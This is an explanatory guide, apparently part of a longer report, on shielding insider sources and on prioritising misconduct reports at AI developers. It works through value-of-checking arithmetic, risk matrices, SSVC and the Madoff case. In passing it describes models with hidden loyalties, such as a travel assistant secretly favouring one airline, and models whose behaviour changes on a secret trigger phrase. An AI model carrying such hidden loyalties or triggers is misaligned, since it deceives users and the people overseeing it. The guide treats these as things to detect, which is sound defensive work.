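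Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, lets technology workers put an account of their concerns and any documents into an encrypted online "safe". They can ask for help at once or leave the material there in case others report something similar. Psst's lawyers look for matches and can advise the people concerned on whether to approach a regulator, a journalist or nobody. Having lawyers involved helps because the law protects confidential talks with a lawyer far better than talks with a friend. Workers should still ask how Psst would respond to a court order, and how it would detect two friends who had agreed to accuse a third person.

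There is less reason to wait with a suspected hidden loyalty, because a user who got one strange answer can usually send the same prompt again or ask someone else to.

### Checking a claim without exposing its source

Suppose the engineer tells a regulator that somebody switched off logging for two hours on 12 March on the server that holds the model weights, and that only four people know. If an official asks the company what happened on 12 March, its managers will realise that one of the four has talked. Officials should therefore ask the source who else knows each fact before using it.

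A broader document request protects the engineer better. The official can ask for every change to the logging settings on every storage system since January. If 300 engineers use those systems, any of them might have prompted the request, or there might have been no tip at all. If the two-hour gap happened, it will show up in the records, and the official can ask the company to explain every gap, including that one. The case can then rest on the company's own records, so the engineer may never have to testify.

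Routine inspections can also hide the fact that a regulator has received a tip, but only if the regulator inspects companies without tips too. If every visit follows a tip, a visit reveals that there was one. If the regulator makes 20 visits a year and only five follow a tip, a company that is visited can infer only a 25% chance that someone informed on it. The EU's AI Office must state the purpose of a formal request for information, but checking whether a developer meets its security duties is sufficient, and the office need not mention a tip.

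To protect the source during interviews, the official should ask everyone on the team, including the source, the same questions and spend about as long with each person. Each question should be one that a news article, a former employee or a customer could also have prompted. The official shouldn't show anyone a document that the source supplied, because the company may have given each reader a slightly different copy. The FBI can keep details from another police force if sharing them would reveal who a source is, although under its guidelines it should share what it safely can.

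Broad requests take up the time of people who have done nothing wrong, and they can warn a real spy that someone is interested in the logs. The official should therefore begin with an order to preserve all the relevant records, which takes effect before anyone has to search them. If weights could be stolen that night, the official may have to ask about 12 March directly, because a vague question would get a vague answer, but should first warn the engineer and, if possible, get her agreement.

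Testing a claim about a model can also expose the person who made it. An insider might say that a model changes its behaviour when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which only three engineers know. If an official types the phrase into an ordinary account, the developer can find it in its logs and work out who talked. The official could hide the phrase among thousands of other test prompts, spread over many accounts. Obtaining a copy of the weights and running the model on the regulator's own computers would be safer still, because the developer couldn't see the prompts.

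## Deciding which report to examine first

A careful check takes skilled people's time, and a security team or regulator may receive several reports in the same week. Credibility alone is a poor basis for deciding which to examine first.

Suppose an AI developer receives two reports on a Monday. An anonymous message claims that someone is copying the weights of an unreleased model, and the security team thinks there is a 2% chance that this is true. A manager reports, with a screenshot, that a contractor emailed some customers' records to his private account last year, which the team thinks is 60% likely. The second report is 30 times as likely to be true, but the records left long ago, so little will change if the team waits until Friday to examine it. If someone is copying the weights, Friday will probably be too late to stop them.

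### The value of a check

The team should consider the probability that the report is true, the harm it can still prevent, the time left to prevent it, whether evidence may vanish, the cost of checking, and the harm to anyone wrongly suspected. A simple formula combines them:

**value of checking = *p* × *L* × *r* − *c***

Here *p* is the probability that the report is true, *L* is the loss the team can still avoid, *r* is the chance that a check finds the wrongdoing if the report is true, and *c* is the cost of the check. *L* and *c* need the same unit, which in these examples is $10,000. The team might estimate:

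- Copying of weights: 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.8 − 2 = **14**
- Contractor's email: 0.6 × 10 × 0.9 − 1 = **4.4**

It should check the weights first, even though it is 98% sure that nobody is copying them.

*L* excludes irreversible damage, so it shrinks with every file a thief copies. *r* falls if evidence disappears, so the team should save logs and footage for every report before ranking any.

The harm to someone wrongly suspected is part of *c*. Suppose the anonymous message named an engineer, and searching his desk in front of his colleagues would do him 15 units of harm if he were innocent. The expected harm is 0.98 × 15, or 14.7, which lowers the value of checking from 14 to −0.7. The same report can therefore justify quietly checking the transfer logs but not searching his desk in public.

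A positive value means that a check is worth doing, but the order also depends on how much value would be lost by waiting. Suppose each check takes a day, and a day's delay would halve the loss that the team could still avoid by catching a thief. By Tuesday, the value of checking the weights would fall by 8 units to 6, while the value of checking the email would stay at 4.4. The team would therefore lose 8 units by starting with the email and nothing by starting with the weights, even if checking the email were worth 20.

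### How the order changes with the guesses

All these numbers are guesses, and different guesses can change the order. The two checks would be equally valuable if the chance of theft were 0.8% instead of 2%, or if the avoidable loss were $4 million instead of $10 million. If *p*, *L* and *r* for the theft are each half of what the team guessed, the value of checking that report falls from 14 to zero.

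Few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.8% chance, but the possible mistakes aren't equally serious. Checking the transfer logs and finding nothing wastes 2 units, while ignoring a true report gives up an 80% chance of avoiding a loss of 1,000.

The team should rank the reports using both a low and a high guess for each number. If the order stays the same, the team doesn't need to argue about the exact figures. If it changes, the team should look for something it can check quickly that would narrow the range. For example, it might take five minutes to find out whether the server named in the message exists.

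### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank problems with a risk matrix, a table with categories of probability along one side, categories of severity along the other and a priority in each cell. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reproduces one from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C. In this matrix, a hazard that is "improbable" and "catastrophic" gets medium priority, and so does one that is "probable" and "marginal". The first is a fair description of the weight theft and the second of the contractor's email, so the matrix can't help the team choose between them. If someone calls the theft "critical" instead of "catastrophic", its priority drops to low and the email comes first.

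Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these problems are general. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller risk higher. In an example that Krisper takes from Cox, one leak loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another loses 10 pounds once a week. The military matrix would give the second leak a higher priority, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week in total. An engineer who takes a few files every night could escape attention in the same way.

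Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when more severe hazards are less frequent. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15, so its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.09. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. This matters for AI developers because the gravest accusations they receive are often the least likely to be true.

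The problem may be smaller in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), and risks rated low differed by a factor of up to 1,000. But the matrix ranked the observed infections in the right order, and the researchers had to generate extra data points to reproduce Cox's reversal. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions.

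A matrix is quick and can reveal disagreements within a team, but it is poorly suited to ranking accusations because it omits how much time is left, what evidence may disappear and the resources a check would take. The formula includes these, though it can make rough guesses look precise. Krisper recommends estimating a range for each input, which is also a good way to use the formula.

### Decision trees for software flaws

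Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method for deciding which software flaws to deal with first. The user answers a fixed series of questions, and each combination of answers leads to a decision without any arithmetic. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps outsiders and software suppliers deal with flaws, describes the version it uses in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination*. Its analysts can decline a report, track it without overt action, or coordinate a response.

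This decision tree would handle many accusations badly. CERT/CC declines most reports that are already public, but Coxon's announcement on a podcast that there were spies at two AI companies didn't mean that anyone had checked the claim. It also declines most cases in which the reporter hasn't contacted the supplier, but a witness who contacted the accused first could warn a thief.

The yes-or-no question about credibility is a bigger problem. In its summary of the tree, CERT/CC says it declines reports that aren't credible. The full list of outcomes is slightly less strict, but a non-credible report about a single supplier never gets beyond "track". A team that classed the anonymous message about weights as not credible would only watch for developments, even if the weights were being stolen.

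CERT/CC's *Report Credibility* tells analysts to presume at first that a report is credible, because doing some extra work on a bad report is better than rejecting a good one. That presumption is sensible for software, since testing a program for a flaw rarely hurts anyone, but it is riskier when the report accuses a person.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has its own version of the tree. Its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists five inputs, including whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. An AI developer similarly needs to ask whether the alleged wrongdoing is still going on. It also needs to ask whether evidence may vanish and whether a check could harm an innocent person. Neither tree includes these questions, because a software flaw stays in place until someone fixes it and has no reputation that a check could damage.

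CERT/CC encourages organisations to adapt its decision trees, and a very short one would help an AI developer in the first hour. If serious harm could happen or evidence could disappear before the next working day, someone should take a protective measure at once. The team can then rank the remaining work with the formula. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* also recommends recording the time of every decision, because the information behind it changes.

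### A queue of six reports

Suppose four more reports reach the developer on the same Monday, 1 March. All the estimates below are invented.

| Report | Kind of claim | *p* | *L* | *r* | *c* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital says a customer is using the developer's model to attack its network | Covert misuse | 0.3 | 100 | 0.9 | 1 | 26 |
| An anonymous message says someone is copying model weights | Data theft | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 2 | 14 |
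| An anonymous note says the head of security secretly uses an unreleased model for a friend's business | Covert misuse | 0.1 | 100 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 |
| A manager says a contractor took customers' records last year | Data theft | 0.6 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.4 |
| A customer says the developer's travel assistant secretly favours one airline | Hidden loyalty | 0.1 | 80 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| An employee says a researcher is secretly working for a foreign state | Hidden allegiance | 0.03 | 200 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |

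The contractor report is the most likely to be true but ranks fourth. The order of the last four reports isn't worth debating at length, because the travel assistant report would move from fifth to third if it were twice as likely to be true.

Each report needs an owner and a review date as well as a rank.

| Report | First check | Protective measure | Person responsible | Review | What would raise it | What would close it |
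|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack | Compare the account's activity with the times of the attack | Pause the account and save its logs | Head of the customer misuse team | 1 March, noon | Prompts that contain the hospital's network addresses | Proof that the hospital had hired the customer to test its defences |
| Weight copying | Compare large transfers with the backup schedule | Require a second person to approve large transfers, and save the logs | Security engineer on duty | 1 March, 6 p.m. | A transfer that no scheduled job explains | Complete logs in which every transfer has an explanation |
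| Head of security | Compare his use of the model with his approved work | Copy the logs to a place he can't reach | Chair of the board's audit committee | 3 March | Missing logs, or prompts about the friend's business | Complete logs that show only approved work |
| Contractor | Search the email records for the message | Confirm that his account is closed | Privacy officer | 5 March | More records, or signs that he passed them on | Evidence that the file held only made-up test data |
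| Travel assistant | Repeat the customer's prompts with the airlines' names swapped | Show travellers every fare in order of price | A tester from outside the team that built it | 8 March | The preference recurs in new tasks but not in other companies' models | The preference disappears, or the customer had been told about it |
| Researcher | Ask the employee what she saw herself, and check his declared outside work | Review access for everyone in his role | An investigator who doesn't work with him | 15 March | An undeclared contract, or downloads his work doesn't explain | The employee was only repeating gossip and his records show nothing unusual |

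Most of the protective measures take minutes, so the team should start them all on Monday morning, before it finishes any checks. Different people can then work on the reports in parallel. The team should examine the hospital's report first because an attack may be under way and the account's logs are easy to read.

The report about the researcher has a low value mainly because the company can lawfully see little of his private life. Questioning him would reveal more, but he is probably innocent. If a formal investigation would do an innocent man 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 9.7 units, far more than the good the check is likely to do.

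The ranking should change as the results of checks come in. If the transfer logs show nothing unusual, the probability that someone is copying the weights falls from 2% to about 0.4%. Another independent check of the same quality would then have a value of about 1.3, and that report would drop to fifth place.

Review dates stop weak reports from sitting at the bottom of the queue for ever. CERT/CC similarly says that when a company defers a flaw, it is choosing not to act now rather than never to act. If the investigator has found nothing against the researcher by 15 March, she should close the report or write down a specific reason to keep it open.

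### Planted and malicious reports

Anyone who knows how a company ranks reports can exploit the ranking. A competitor could accuse the company's best researcher, hoping to get her suspended. A state could send alarming messages to keep investigators busy while its agent copies files, or to make employees suspicious of colleagues from a particular country. An aggrieved colleague may be more convincing than either, because he can mix a false accusation with true details. A real thief could accuse the person most likely to report him, so that her later report looks like revenge.

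*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that methods built for accidents and engineering failures can misjudge what terrorists will do, because terrorists gather information and compare options before they act. Similarly, a team may have learned from past reports that 2% of messages about stolen model weights are true. That figure is no longer reliable once an adversary discovers that the team always responds to such messages within the hour.

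*L* is the easiest number for a malicious reporter to inflate. If the team accepted a claim that $1 billion was at stake, a report with a 0.1% chance of being true would have a value of 78 and go to the top of the queue. The team should make its own estimate of *L* from what the named system holds. CERT/CC tells its analysts to separate the question of whether a flaw exists from its claimed impact, and to be more sceptical when the claimed impact is extreme.

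The team should group reports that need the same check. Investigating fifty fake messages about model weights separately would cost the company $1 million, but one search of the transfer logs can check them all. The team should also keep somebody working on the rest of the queue during an alarm, and examine a few low-ranked reports at random each month so that nobody can count on such reports being ignored.

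Evidence can be fake too. If an anonymous message directs investigators to a stolen file on an employee's laptop, they should first find out when the file appeared, which account put it there and who else could use the laptop.

A motive to lie makes a person's word weaker evidence, but doesn't refute the claim. If people with a grudge report innocent colleagues five times as often as other people do, the likelihood ratio of 20 in the first section's illustration falls to 4, and the probability after the report is 0.4% instead of 2%. But if the report leads to a log entry that the accuser couldn't have faked, the grudge hardly matters.

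Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave motive too much weight when they assessed reports about Bernard Madoff, who ran a Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money). The analyst Harry Markopolos first raised questions with the SEC in 2001, and in 2005 he sent it a report titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes an SEC investigator's objection that Markopolos's "motives are to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud". This objection is weak because someone who wants a reward for exposing a fraud normally needs the fraud to be real. The investigator also thought Markopolos didn't understand Madoff's business well enough, which was a fairer reason for doubt but not a reason to skip an easy test.

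The SEC could have asked the depository that holds American shares whether Madoff had the shares he claimed. Posner's *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled* summarises the official finding that staff never followed up a simple inquiry that would have exposed him. If there had been only a 1% chance of fraud, a 90% chance that a check would detect it, and $1 billion of losses still avoidable, the check would have had an expected benefit of $9 million for a few hours' work. The trustee who liquidated Madoff's firm later estimated that the fraud cost investors at least $21.2 billion.

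The Madoff case looks easier in hindsight than it was, because people forget the many reports to the SEC that were wrong. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that the SEC received at least six complaints and carried out three examinations and two investigations, but none of them was thorough and competent. Giving a report high priority achieves little if the check has almost no chance of finding the truth.

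### Reports about the people who run triage

Nobody should triage a report about themselves, their manager or a failure they might be blamed for. In the queue above, the head of security shouldn't decide what to do about the note accusing him. The people who built the travel assistant shouldn't judge the complaint about it either, even if nobody accuses them of planting a hidden loyalty in it.

A report may accuse the person who would review it, and the company has to prepare for this before such a report arrives. It can send every report to two recipients who don't answer to the same manager, such as the security team and the board's audit committee. If only the security team received reports, its head could close one about himself without anyone else knowing it existed.

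The committee also needs evidence that the accused doesn't control. The head of security may be able to edit the logs, so the chair should get a copy from the cloud provider or another engineering team before the head of security hears about the note. An outside specialist can then read the copy.

A thief could exploit this rule by accusing the head of security to get him removed from an investigation. The head of security should therefore step aside only from the report about him and any that may be connected with it, unless stronger evidence appears. The message about weight copying might be connected, since it arrived on the same day. Until the committee has checked whether it is, the engineer on duty should report to the committee's chair about both.

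Some reports accuse the company's leadership, for example when an employee says that executives ordered a hidden loyalty in a model. Nobody on the staff is independent enough to triage that report. The board should give it to an outside investigator with access to the training records, and the employee may need to go to a regulator if the board is involved too.

People can close good reports because of inexperience as well as conflicts of interest. In its *Report of Investigation*, the SEC Office of Inspector General blamed the failure to uncover Madoff's fraud partly on inexperienced staff. It also looked for improper ties between Madoff and the staff who had examined him, and found none that had influenced their work.

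An outsider who rereads a random sample of closed reports can catch both bias and incompetence. If a company has wrongly closed 10% of a large number of reports, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one that was wrongly closed. The outsider should choose the sample and be able to reopen a report without asking the person who closed it.
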